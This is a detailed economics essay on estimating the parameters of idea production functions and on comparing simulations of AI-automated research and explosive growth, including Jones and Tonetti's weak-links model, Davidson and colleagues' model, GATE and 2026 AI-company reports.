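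They then divided productivity growth by the number of researchers to get research productivity. It fell steeply, because the number of researchers rose enormously while productivity growth was flat or falling. This implies that percentage gains were getting harder to achieve, since research productivity would otherwise have stayed constant.

Dividing the growth rate of technology by that of research input gives a quick estimate of r if technology grows at a steady rate. Productivity grew 1.41% a year and research input 5.15%, which makes r about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues used a slightly different method and got 0.32, which means 1 − φ = 3.1 if λ = 1. They also estimated r for individual technologies.

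| Technology | 1 − φ, if λ = 1 | r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 |
| American economy | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Corn and soybeans | 6 to 7 | 0.14–0.17 |

The individual cases are not a random sample, because Bloom and colleagues dropped many technologies whose relevant research they could not identify. For example, electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all helped lower the price of light, and the team didn't know how to add up all the work that contributed.

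The estimate for the whole economy also depends on how economists count researchers. If research input had grown at the 2.1% that Growiec and colleagues find for research employment, the same productivity growth would imply an r of 0.67. Productivity is hard to measure too, because economists calculate it as the growth they can't explain by other means. For China's productivity growth between 1978 and 2004, Erdil and colleagues cite one estimate of 3.6% a year and another of about zero.

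The difference in units is easier to fix. Jones's r of one third applies to technology that multiplies only labour, so the equivalent value for total factor productivity is 0.2.

Erdil and colleagues re-estimated r from the same American data with a statistical model that allows for random ups and downs in productivity. They found r = 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06 if λ is positive. That is close to the original estimate, but they could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that the number of researchers has no effect on productivity. The American data alone are therefore only weak evidence for the theory's basic premise. The premise seems very plausible for other reasons, but anyone who uses r = 0.32 is relying on those reasons as well as on the data.

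Growiec and colleagues dispute the interpretation too. They measure research output by patent applications, which grew 3.2% a year, faster than the number of researchers, so applications per researcher rose. They conclude that ideas have not become harder to find, but that finding them takes more and better equipment, which has been scarce.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. New patents per researcher rose 1.1% a year, but fell 1.3% a year when measured as a percentage of all patents in force. Percentage gains therefore became harder to achieve, as they do whenever φ is below 1. The rest of the disagreement depends on what a patent is worth. Firms may have become more willing to patent small inventions, in which case patent counts overstate the growth of ideas. Growiec and colleagues report that their main results largely hold when they use important patents or adjusted productivity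 figures instead.

#### Software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated the returns to software research in five fields, but only computer chess had detailed data. For chess they used Stockfish, a free program that volunteers have improved since 2013. They measured technology by how little computation the program needed to play at a given strength, and research input by the number of tests its developers ran each day.

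| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

The range for chess comes from the standard error of 0.15. In the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years and a count of people who had published papers. They combined these data with deliberately vague starting assumptions about the parameters, so those results depend partly on the assumptions. Modellers often use a value of about 1 for software, but this is a compromise between these fields, and Erdil and colleagues do not estimate a common value.

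For the chess engine Stockfish, dividing annual efficiency growth (55%) by annual growth in testing (23%) gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. This quick method works only once growth has reached a steady rate, which takes a long time if λ is small.

Ho and Whitfill applied the method based on published papers to language models and again found a central estimate above 1 with a very wide range. But papers are a poor measure of effort. For example, language models use residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, and a count of papers about language leaves out the people who developed them.

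They therefore also tried a measure based on OpenAI's computing, which grew 130% a year, and its staff, which grew 85%. If computing gets a weight of two thirds, in line with its share of spending, research input grew about 115% a year. Software efficiency grew about 110% a year, so r is about 110/115, or 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues get exactly 1 from similar reasoning, because they take both software efficiency and research input to have tripled each year.

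The result that r is 1 depends on the uncertain estimate of software progress. With research input still tripling, r would be 0.83 if software efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, and 2.1 if it grew tenfold. Both calculations also leave out university research, which has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. Including it would lower the growth of research input and raise r.

If the number of chips for experiments stays fixed, giving computing a weight of two thirds divides the effective returns by three. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this brings all their estimates below 1.

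A more basic doubt is whether the idea production function can handle a sudden supply of AI researchers. Economists designed it for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, but AI could multiply research input many times over. The equation then predicts almost instant progress, even though experiments take time to run. Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which research input and existing software are complements, so adding researchers can speed up progress only so far at any moment. That version is more realistic but even harder to estimate.

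A modeller should match r to the technology that A describes. An r of 1 suits a model in which A is the efficiency of AI software. In a model of the whole economy, an r of 1 would make technology grow three times as fast as the running example's r of 0.32 would, only because software is easier to improve than most things.

#### Why λ and φ are hard to separate

If research input and technology have both grown at constant rates, the data give only one equation, λ × g_E = (1 − φ) × g, for two unknowns, λ and φ. With research input growing 3.1% a year and technology 1%, λ = 1 and 1 − φ = 3.1 fit perfectly, and so do λ = 0.5 and 1 − φ = 1.55.

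To tell λ and φ apart, economists need periods when research speeds up or slows down, because the immediate response of growth depends on λ alone. The American data contain almost no such periods. Productivity and the number of researchers rose almost together, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues estimate that 67 years of data provide only about as much information for separating the two parameters as three independent observations would. They estimate λ at 1.33 (standard error 0.8) and 1 − φ at 5.4 (standard error 2.5).

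Chess is a better case because the amount of testing fluctuated. The estimates for chess are λ = 0.39 and 1 − φ = 0.48, each with a standard error below 0.1. A λ of 0.39 means that doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 31%. Earlier reviews of many studies also found that duplicated work considerably reduces the effect of extra researchers, so the running example's λ = 1 is probably too high.

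Modellers often choose λ and use it with r to calculate φ. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, takes r = 1.25 for software, assumes λ = 0.4, and obtains 1 − φ = 0.4/1.25 = 0.32. (The running example's r is also 0.32, but it is a different parameter.) If someone later changes λ or φ without updating the other, they can change r unintentionally. *GATE*'s documentation later uses λ = 0.14 with the same 0.32 to set the constant δ. If the model itself used that pair, r would be 0.44, and software progress would slow down instead of accelerating as intended.

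### AI's input share (s)

The estimates of s from American research budgets and from the computer vision study by Besiroglu and colleagues range from 3% to around 35%. Research budgets at AI companies imply much higher values. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing, which gives computing a share of 59%. Ho and Whitfill raise this to about 75% after excluding staff who don't do research, adding the stock that employees receive as pay, and counting more kinds of research spending.

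Most of this computing is used for experiments, but the running example needs the share of the machines that do researchers' work. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on machines for that work. The share must still be small in the rest of the economy. A value of 0.2 is a plausible middle case for the coming decades, though it is more of a guess than the other parameter values.

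### Elasticity of substitution (σ)

#### Research equipment and researchers

Growiec and colleagues estimate σ from American data for 1968–2019. They fit a CES function in which research capital and researchers produce patents, and they let the productivity of each input change over time. Otherwise, a rise in researchers' productivity could look like substitution. They find a σ of 0.7 to 0.8, clearly below 1, so capital and researchers are complements.

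The measure of capital is the weakest ingredient. It is the sum of past research investment from the national accounts, depreciated at 15% a year, while some other studies put depreciation above 30%. The accounts value research investment largely by its cost, much of which is researchers' wages. The capital series therefore reflects the number and pay of researchers as well as their laboratories and computers, which makes it hard to separate capital from research labor.

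AI capital would be much more useful with a σ of 0.75 than with a σ of 0.5. If the two inputs start with equal shares, increasing one of them without limit while the other stays fixed multiplies research input by at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 8 when σ is 0.75 and 2 when σ is 0.5.

| σ | Largest possible increase in research input |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.7 | 5-fold |
| 0.8 | 16-fold |
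| 0.83 | about 30-fold |
| 0.9 | 512-fold |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers σ = 0.83, with computing as the scarce input. Even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would then speed up AI software progress only about 30-fold. That would still be an enormous change, so complements rule out much less when σ is close to 1. In the running example, the long-run growth rate is 0.32% for every value of σ in the table, but AI's input share takes 73 years to fall from 50% to 1% when σ = 0.75, compared with 24 years when σ = 0.5.

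#### Computing and staff at AI companies

Whitfill and Wu assume that an AI company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and computing for the research it wants to do. If computing gets cheaper relative to wages, the company uses more computing per employee, and the size of this response reveals σ:

log(computing/staff) = σ × log(wage/price of computing) + constant

The estimated σ of 2.58 means that when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies use 2.58% more computing per employee. The estimate uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

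To count full-size experiments instead, they divide research computing by the computing needed to train a leading model. This adds training computing to the right-hand side of the equation, and σ drops to −0.10.

Measurement error does not explain the gap between the two versions. After allowing for uncertainty in the data, the 95% range for the version with raw computing is about 1.3 to 3.9, entirely above 1. The range for the version with full-size experiments ends at about 0.7, so it is entirely below 1.

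The two estimates of σ differ because the price of raw computing fell relative to wages while the price of full-size experiments rose. Spending shifted towards computing, which suggests that computing and researchers are substitutes if computing got cheaper, but complements if it got more expensive. If the raw-computing version were right, adding training computing should not have changed σ. The change counts in favour of the version with experiments, although both could be wrong.

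But the version with experiments has a serious flaw of its own. Whitfill and Wu set research computing to one third of training computing, so training computing appears on both sides of the equation. Subtracting it from both sides leaves only the number of staff on the left. The estimate of σ therefore comes entirely from how staff numbers varied with prices and training computing, and contains no information about how many experiments companies chose to run. For the same reason, the fact that this version explains 98% of the variation is not much evidence for it.

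Computing per employee at AI companies has grown by orders of magnitude without research stalling, which is some indirect evidence against a very low σ for raw computing. It provides little evidence about σ for full-size experiments, whose number may hardly have changed.

#### What the estimates leave out

Neither study measures the elasticity in the running example, which describes how well an AI system that does research can replace a human researcher. Growiec and colleagues study buildings, instruments and computers that help researchers. Whitfill and Wu study the computing that runs researchers' experiments, and assume that AI did none of the thinking before 2025.

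Estimates from other settings are no better suited. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks in the whole economy, and the estimates in the computer vision study are near 1. For research by people and AI systems together, σ could plausibly be above or below 1.

### Which parameter matters most

The next table changes one parameter at a time. The middle case has n = 1%, m = 20%, r = 0.32, s = 0.2 and σ = 1, and gives long-run technology growth of 1.5% a year.

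| Parameter | Low value | High value | Growth with low value | Growth with high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers, n | −0.5% | 3% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Returns to research, r | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| AI capital, m | 7.5% | 40% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| AI's input share, s | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | below 1 | above 1 | 0.32% | 6.5% |

The high value for n includes a rising research share, so it could last for decades but not forever. The low value for σ assumes machines take over no new tasks. Continuing automation would raise the growth rate implied by that value.

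The elasticity of substitution matters most by a wide margin. Moving it from one side of 1 to the other changes long-run growth by a factor of 20, while replacing the low value of r with the high one changes growth by a factor of 2.4. The elasticity also determines how much the other parameters matter, including the growth of AI capital.

| σ | m = 7.5% | m = 20% | m = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0.32% | 0.32% | 0.32% |
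| 1 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Above 1 | 2.4% | 6.5% | 12.9% |

A better forecast of AI capital would greatly improve the estimate of the long-run growth rate if people and machines are substitutes, but not at all if they are complements. AI's input share is the second most influential parameter in the one-at-a-time comparison, but today's share affects the long-run rate only when σ is exactly 1.

In the middle case, research input initially grows 4.8% a year for all three values of σ. After 20 years, it grows 2.3% a year if σ is 0.75, still 4.8% if σ is 1, and 14.7% if σ is 2.58.

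Experiments could measure σ sooner than that. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, perhaps with AI systems supplying the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

But doubling may be too small a change to settle the question. If the two inputs start with equal shares, doubling one of them raises research input by 33% when σ is 0.5, by 41% when σ is 1, and by 50% when the inputs are perfect substitutes. A manager could not guess accurately enough to tell these apart. Multiplying one input by ten raises research input 1.8-fold, 3.2-fold and 5.5-fold in the same three cases, and a well-designed experiment might detect those differences.

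## Simulating the transition and comparing published results

With the middle values from the parameter comparison (n = 1%, m = 20%, r = 0.32, s = 0.2 and σ = 1), long-run technology growth is 1.5% a year. If λ = 1 and technology starts out growing 1% a year, growth reaches only 1.3% after 20 years. The gap is far larger in one of the simulations below, where growth eventually reaches 19% a year but is still about 2.5% after 50 years. A forecast for 2040 or 2060 therefore requires a simulation, which moves the economy forward in short steps and records its path.

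### How to run a simulation

The modeller first chooses starting values. If A and E both start at 1, the idea production function makes initial technology growth equal to δ, so 1% initial growth requires δ = 0.01. The modeller then chooses a rule for how each quantity changes over time. Human researchers might grow 1% a year. AI capital might grow at a fixed rate, or it might grow through investment of a share of output, minus the machines that wear out. Automation might proceed at a fixed speed x, or firms might automate a task once machines become cheaper than people.

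Each step then repeats the same calculations:

1. Work out which tasks machines do, and combine people and machines into E.
2. Calculate technology growth, g = δ × E^λ / A^(1 − φ).
3. Calculate output and divide it between consumption, investment and research.
4. Update technology, AI capital and the number of researchers, and start again.

In the middle case, research input grows 4.8% in the first year while the increase in A makes percentage gains 3.1% harder to achieve. The growth rate therefore rises by 1.7%, from 1% to 1.017%.

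A time step of one year is usually short enough when growth is slow. In the earlier example where research input suddenly starts to grow 20% a year, annual steps give technology growth of 3.6% after ten years, compared with 3.7% in the exact solution.

Simulating explosive growth requires much shorter time steps. Jones and Tonetti use a simple equation as a rough guide to explosions. In it, output initially grows 4.2% a year and becomes infinite after 22.5 years. With annual steps, simulated output is only 11 times its starting level in year 23, and it can never become infinite because each step adds a finite amount. A common solution is to shorten the steps as growth speeds up, so that no quantity changes by more than about 1% per step.

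Before trusting the results, a modeller should halve the time step and confirm that the path barely changes. A long simulation should also approach the solved growth rate. In the middle case, growth should be 1.54% after 100 years, close to the solved rate of 1.55%. With AI capital switched off, growth should settle at 0.32%.

### Jones and Tonetti's model of weak links

Jones and Tonetti's simulation is the most detailed attempt to base a transition path on past automation. Tasks in their model are complements (σ = 0.3), and they call these tasks "weak links" because the scarcest ones limit output.

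#### What unlimited AI would add today

Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changed. Output would rise by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2% of the American economy. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. The formula gives these one-time gains in output:

| σ | Software (2% of costs) | Cognitive work (a third) | Half of all inputs |
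|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |

*Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports a figure from Jones's article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, a 19% gain from an AI that replaces half of all inputs. This figure matches σ = 0.2, but the result is very sensitive to σ, and at σ = 1 the gain is infinite for any share of inputs replaced. The calculation leaves out any effect of AI on research.

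#### Automation that responds to costs

In the full model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within each task, though their productivity in it may differ. A firm uses a machine for a task when the machine's rental cost divided by its productivity is no higher than the worker's wage divided by the worker's productivity. The model therefore determines the speed of automation from how fast machines improve and wages rise.

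When a task switches from people to machines, the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks after 1950. For several individual industries, starting in 1987, they estimate a loss of 50% or slightly more. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, likewise attributes around half of past growth to automation.

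These estimates depend on how many tasks firms have automated, which no official statistic measures. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years, a measurement they call "heroic". By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so they took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. In the computer industry, the rate was 4.2%. If the true rates were half as high, machines' estimated lead over people in annual improvement would shrink from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1 for business as a whole.

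#### The strength of the feedback

Jones and Tonetti simulate the future with a model in which ideas raise the productivity of both machines and people. Research uses a fixed share of output, so automating the production of goods also automates research. Ideas get harder to find at a rate of 1 − φ = 3, with λ = 1.

The simulation uses two sets of values. In the business calibration, machines keep improving at the average pace of American business. In the computer calibration, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. A 1% increase in ideas makes machines 4.13% more productive in the first case and 9.96% in the second. It makes people 0.5% more productive in both.

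The strength of the feedback is

Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × [0.5 + θ × k/(1 − k)],

where θ is the effect of ideas on machines (4.13 or 9.96) and k is the share of income that goes to capital in the long run, about 0.36. In the business calibration, 1% more research eventually produces 0.33% more ideas, which raise income per person by 0.95%. This pays for 0.95% more research, so Φ is 0.95. When Φ is below 1, income per person eventually grows at

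g = Φ × n/(1 − Φ).

With n = 1%, that is 19% a year. When Φ is above 1, growth is explosive.

The capital share k equals 1/(μ × (1 − σ)), where μ describes how steeply machines' advantage falls from easy tasks to hard ones. The March paper lists μ as 3.46, which would make k 0.41 and Φ 1.13, so growth would explode. But all its reported results fit μ = 3.93, the value it lists for a neighbouring parameter, so it has probably swapped the two.

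A long-run rate of 19% is not a reliable forecast, because Φ is so close to 1. Raising 1 − φ in the running example from 3 to 3.1 lowers the rate to about 12%. If 1 − φ stays at 3, the rate is 7.6% with population growth of 0.4% and zero with a constant population.

#### The business calibration

Growth of income per person approaches its long-run rate very slowly. If income shares are constant and capital keeps pace with output, the model's equations reduce to

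dg/dt = n × g + (1 − 1/Φ) × g².

With Φ just below 1, feedback almost exactly offsets the growing difficulty of ideas, so only population growth raises the growth rate, g. Each year, g can then rise by at most 1% of its current value, for example from 2% to 2.02%. Starting from 2%, it takes 214 years to reach 9.5%, half of 19%.

Jones and Tonetti's full simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 2% and reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. These two results are hard to reconcile, because a 13% gain over 40 years requires growth to average 0.3 percentage points above 2%. If growth rose steadily, it would pass 2.5% by about 2060 rather than 2075. Whichever result is right, the acceleration would be hard to notice in annual data.

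The simulations also vary how automation ends: machines take over every task, all but a few, or a growing share that never reaches 100%. The three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, even though one leads to infinite output and another to growth of about 0.5%.

#### The computer calibration

Here Φ is 2.06. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Output becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always perform some essential tasks.

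The paper's rough guide predicts the explosion after about 23 years, much sooner than in its simulation. The equation for dg/dt above gives 38 years, which fits the simulation well.

The simulation switches the whole economy to the computer industry's pace in 2020, which implies growth of about 5% by 2025. American growth had not accelerated by then, so the simulation is better read as showing that output becomes infinite about 40 years after such a switch, whenever it happens.

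#### How the results changed between versions

In their January slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used σ = 0.5, and growth in the baseline case exploded, with income becoming infinite after roughly 178 years. In March they lowered σ to 0.3, and the same baseline no longer exploded. Jones presented slides with newer figures in May. A July critique, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), cites a version with σ = 0.2 whose fast case matches the one in the May slides.

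| Version | σ | Φ, business calibration | Income above trend, 2040 | Income above trend, 2060 | Growth in 2040, fast case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.5 | 1.40 | 4% | 19% | none simulated |
| March | 0.3 | 0.95 | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
| May | probably 0.2 | not stated | 4% | 15% | 13% |

The long-run outcome changed from an explosion to steady growth, while the forecast for 2040 moved by one percentage point. Jones and Tonetti also approximate Φ from data as

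Φ ≈ [0.5% + x/(1 − σ)]/3%,

where 3% is the initial growth of total output. With x = 1.7%, Φ passes 1 when σ is about 0.32. Estimates of σ are nowhere near precise enough to establish which side of that value the economy is on.

The fast case, which Jones renamed "Moore's Law Everywhere" in May, became faster even though σ probably fell. A lower σ by itself slows growth, so another input must also have changed, most likely the pace at which machines improve.

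### Why Davidson and colleagues get much earlier dates

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek also simulate automated research, and their explosions come within years instead of decades.

| Simulation | Years until output becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues: all software research, 5% of other tasks | about 6 |
| Davidson and colleagues: 20% of all tasks | 9 |
| Davidson and colleagues: 15% of all tasks | 16 |
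| Jones and Tonetti: computer calibration | about 40 |
| Jones and Tonetti: business calibration, March baseline | never |

The values for 15% and 20% come from the note to the figure in Davidson and colleagues' paper. The main text swaps them, which cannot be right because it would mean that more automation delays the explosion.

The shares of tasks in the two models are not comparable. Jones and Tonetti's 81% includes all the tasks already automated by tractors, switchboards and computers, while the 5% in Davidson and colleagues' model covers only tasks newly automated by AI.

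**Substitution between tasks.** Davidson and colleagues combine tasks in Cobb-Douglas form (σ = 1). Suppose machines do tasks that account for 5% of costs and become a million times as productive at them. If σ = 1, output doubles, and further improvement raises it without limit. If σ = 0.3, even infinite productivity in those tasks raises output by only 2.2%. A small amount of automation outside software can therefore cause explosive growth in the Cobb-Douglas model but hardly matter in a model with σ = 0.3.

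**Starting growth.** The fast loop in Davidson and colleagues' model is driven by software and chips, which were both already improving very quickly. Running their equations with λ = 1 and initial growth of 110% a year in software efficiency and 35% in chips gives an explosion after about four and a half years, close to the six years they report. If all the initial growth rates, including population growth, were a tenth as high, the same path would take ten times as long.

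Jones and Tonetti start from economy-wide growth of 2% or 4.2%. This starting rate can affect the date of an explosion more than the strength of the feedback, Φ, does. In the equation for dg/dt, raising the starting rate from 4.2% to 20% while keeping Φ at 2.06 brings the explosion forward from 38 years to 9. Doubling Φ while keeping the starting rate at 4.2% brings it forward only to about 27 years.

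**Investment.** Jones and Tonetti fix investment at 20% of output and start with capital worth 2.5 years of output. At first, new machines add 8% to the stock each year and 5% of the stock wears out, so the number of machines grows 3%. The machines also become 4% or 10% more productive each year, so effective capital initially grows about 7% or 13%. For the number of machines to grow 20% a year at the same investment rate, output would have to be about three times as large relative to the stock. AI capital in Davidson and colleagues' model depends less on investment, because better chips and software multiply what each dollar buys.

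**Gradual or sudden automation.** Davidson and colleagues count their dates from when machines already do the stated share of tasks, so the dates leave out the time needed to reach that share. At the historical pace of 1.7% of remaining tasks a year, machines would need 3 years to take over 5% of tasks and 13 years to take over 20%. They would need 176 years to take over 95% of software research, or 71 years at the computer industry's pace of 4.2%. The six-year result therefore requires much faster automation than in the past, at least in software.

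A break in software research alone is easier to imagine than a break everywhere, because the work is digital and companies can copy a successful system immediately. Neither model shows whether the remaining 5% of tasks in chip-making, laboratories and the wider economy would follow quickly.

#### GATE

*GATE*, Epoch AI's model, represents several of these disputed steps explicitly. It simulates how much society invests in computing, how that computing is divided between training and running AI systems, and how many tasks AI takes over as a result. Research makes both hardware and software more efficient, as in Davidson and colleagues' model.

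The model also imposes adjustment costs on investment in computing and other capital, so expanding quickly costs more per unit than expanding slowly. A company that tries to triple its data centres in a year has to outbid others for electricians, transformers and grid connections, while one that takes ten years can wait for suppliers to expand. These costs spread out a boom that would last only a few years in a model without them.

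Users can change the parameters in *GATE* to test how much a forecast depends on one assumption. This can't establish which assumptions are correct, and the model's added detail brings in more parameters that nobody has measured well.

### Objections to the weak-links result

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that Jones and Tonetti's model contains little that is specific to AI. It has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI research that speeds up further AI research while other fields do not advance. New ideas also improve machines across all tasks by the same rule, whereas companies have strong reasons to direct research at whatever is holding them back. Coey suggests adding digital workers whose number grows with investment, and letting machines make people more productive at the tasks people still do. He also doubts that λ and φ would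 stay the same once AI helps scientists search and combine earlier work.

Small changes of this kind can change the long-run result. In the business calibration, growth becomes explosive if 1 − φ falls from 3 to below 2.86. Growth also becomes explosive if AI turns out to be more general than earlier machines, so that its advantage declines less steeply from easy tasks to hard ones. Lowering μ from 3.93 to 3 raises Φ from 0.95 to 1.42.

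Jones and Tonetti could reply that the next few decades would look much the same, because with Φ = 1.42 and starting growth of 2%, the explosion is still about a century away. They could add that their historical data already include companies' efforts to automate their worst bottlenecks. A digital worker fits into their model as a machine that is productive at many tasks, so a separate term for it would change little unless it made automation much faster. They would find it harder to defend leaving out the loop within AI research, because averaging AI with slower fields hides the part of the economy where an acceleration would start.

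Bayesian Investor instead disputes the speed of automation, expecting robots that match people at general physical work by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity between human and machine tasks no longer matters once machines can do all the work that growth requires, and points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

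This is mostly a dispute about inputs, since Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes once machines take over the last weak links. Jones argues that the large gains come late, because growth accelerates only when machines have taken over the vast majority of the links. He cites self-driving cars as a precedent for slow progress, since they are still spreading more than 20 years after driverless vehicles successfully raced each other in 2005. Bayesian Investor also expects limits such as energy to remain after 2030. Those would be weak links too, so the elasticity between energy and everything else would still matter.

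Better estimates of σ might not resolve the disagreement. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* responds to an argument that AI could raise output enormously if remote work easily substitutes for other work. It objects that an elasticity measured in today's economy cannot show whether a bottleneck exists. Suppose a company can easily replace office visits with video calls but also needs someone to repair its machines. As long as repair workers are plentiful, its data will show easy substitution between remote and on-site work. The bottleneck appears only when remote work becomes so abundant that repairs limit output. A high measured σ is therefore weak evidence against weak links. Conversely, a low σ measured when machines were specialised may understate how easily general-purpose machines can replace people.

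### What AI companies reported in 2026

Faster research should appear first at AI companies, because they use AI most intensively and can observe their own progress. Their reports from late 2026 give conflicting evidence.

#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed one new model's above-trend score to more computing and investment.

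A weak-links model would predict this. Suppose, very roughly, that the 12% of code changes made without human help represent 12% of research tasks. With σ = 0.3 and unlimited AI capital, the same staff could then produce at most 1/(0.88)^(1/0.7) = 1.2 times as much research. A 20% increase spread over a year or more would be hard to see in a capability index.

However, the report does not establish that σ is low. Even with perfect substitution, progress could stay steady if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. In the simulation with perfect substitutes, machines do almost a third of the research by year 20, but technology growth has barely changed. An index can also hide acceleration or create the appearance of it, depending on how its points relate to research output.

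*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that, in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. He might have been describing a real change since October, or the same help in more favourable terms. AI's contribution can also be large without raising the overall pace, if progress would otherwise have slowed. To estimate the feedback, economists would need to know how fast the company would have progressed without AI, and he gave no such figure.

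#### Pretraining loss at OpenAI

The strongest sign of acceleration comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its initial training. OpenAI published its record of this loss on its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). METR calculated from those data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of training runs, would suggest a slowdown.

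If faster software research caused the entire change, and loss falls in proportion to software progress, the idea production function implies that research input rose 7-fold if λ = 1, or nearly 150-fold if λ is 0.39, as in computer chess. People could not have supplied that increase so quickly, but AI possibly could have, since the share of OpenAI's research computing used by internal coding assistants grew 100-fold in six months. The similar magnitudes are suggestive, but most of that computing may have produced routine code instead of new ideas about training.

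Loss can also fall faster for other reasons, such as a sudden increase in training compute, better data, or an important discovery by human researchers. One company's loss on its own code may not represent AI progress in general.

Even if AI caused the acceleration, less than a year of data is too little to tell whether r is above 1, because progress jumps at first for any value of r. An outside observer could infer r from the pace after the jump alone only if the number of chips and the share of tasks automated stayed constant. OpenAI keeps adding chips and automating more work, so they would also need figures for both.

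The data also cover only software research. Jones and Tonetti's model has no separate software sector, so a surge in software research supports Coey's objection without contradicting their forecast for the whole economy. Chip research has five times the weight of software research in Davidson and colleagues' condition, and neither company's report measures how much of the chip research AI does.
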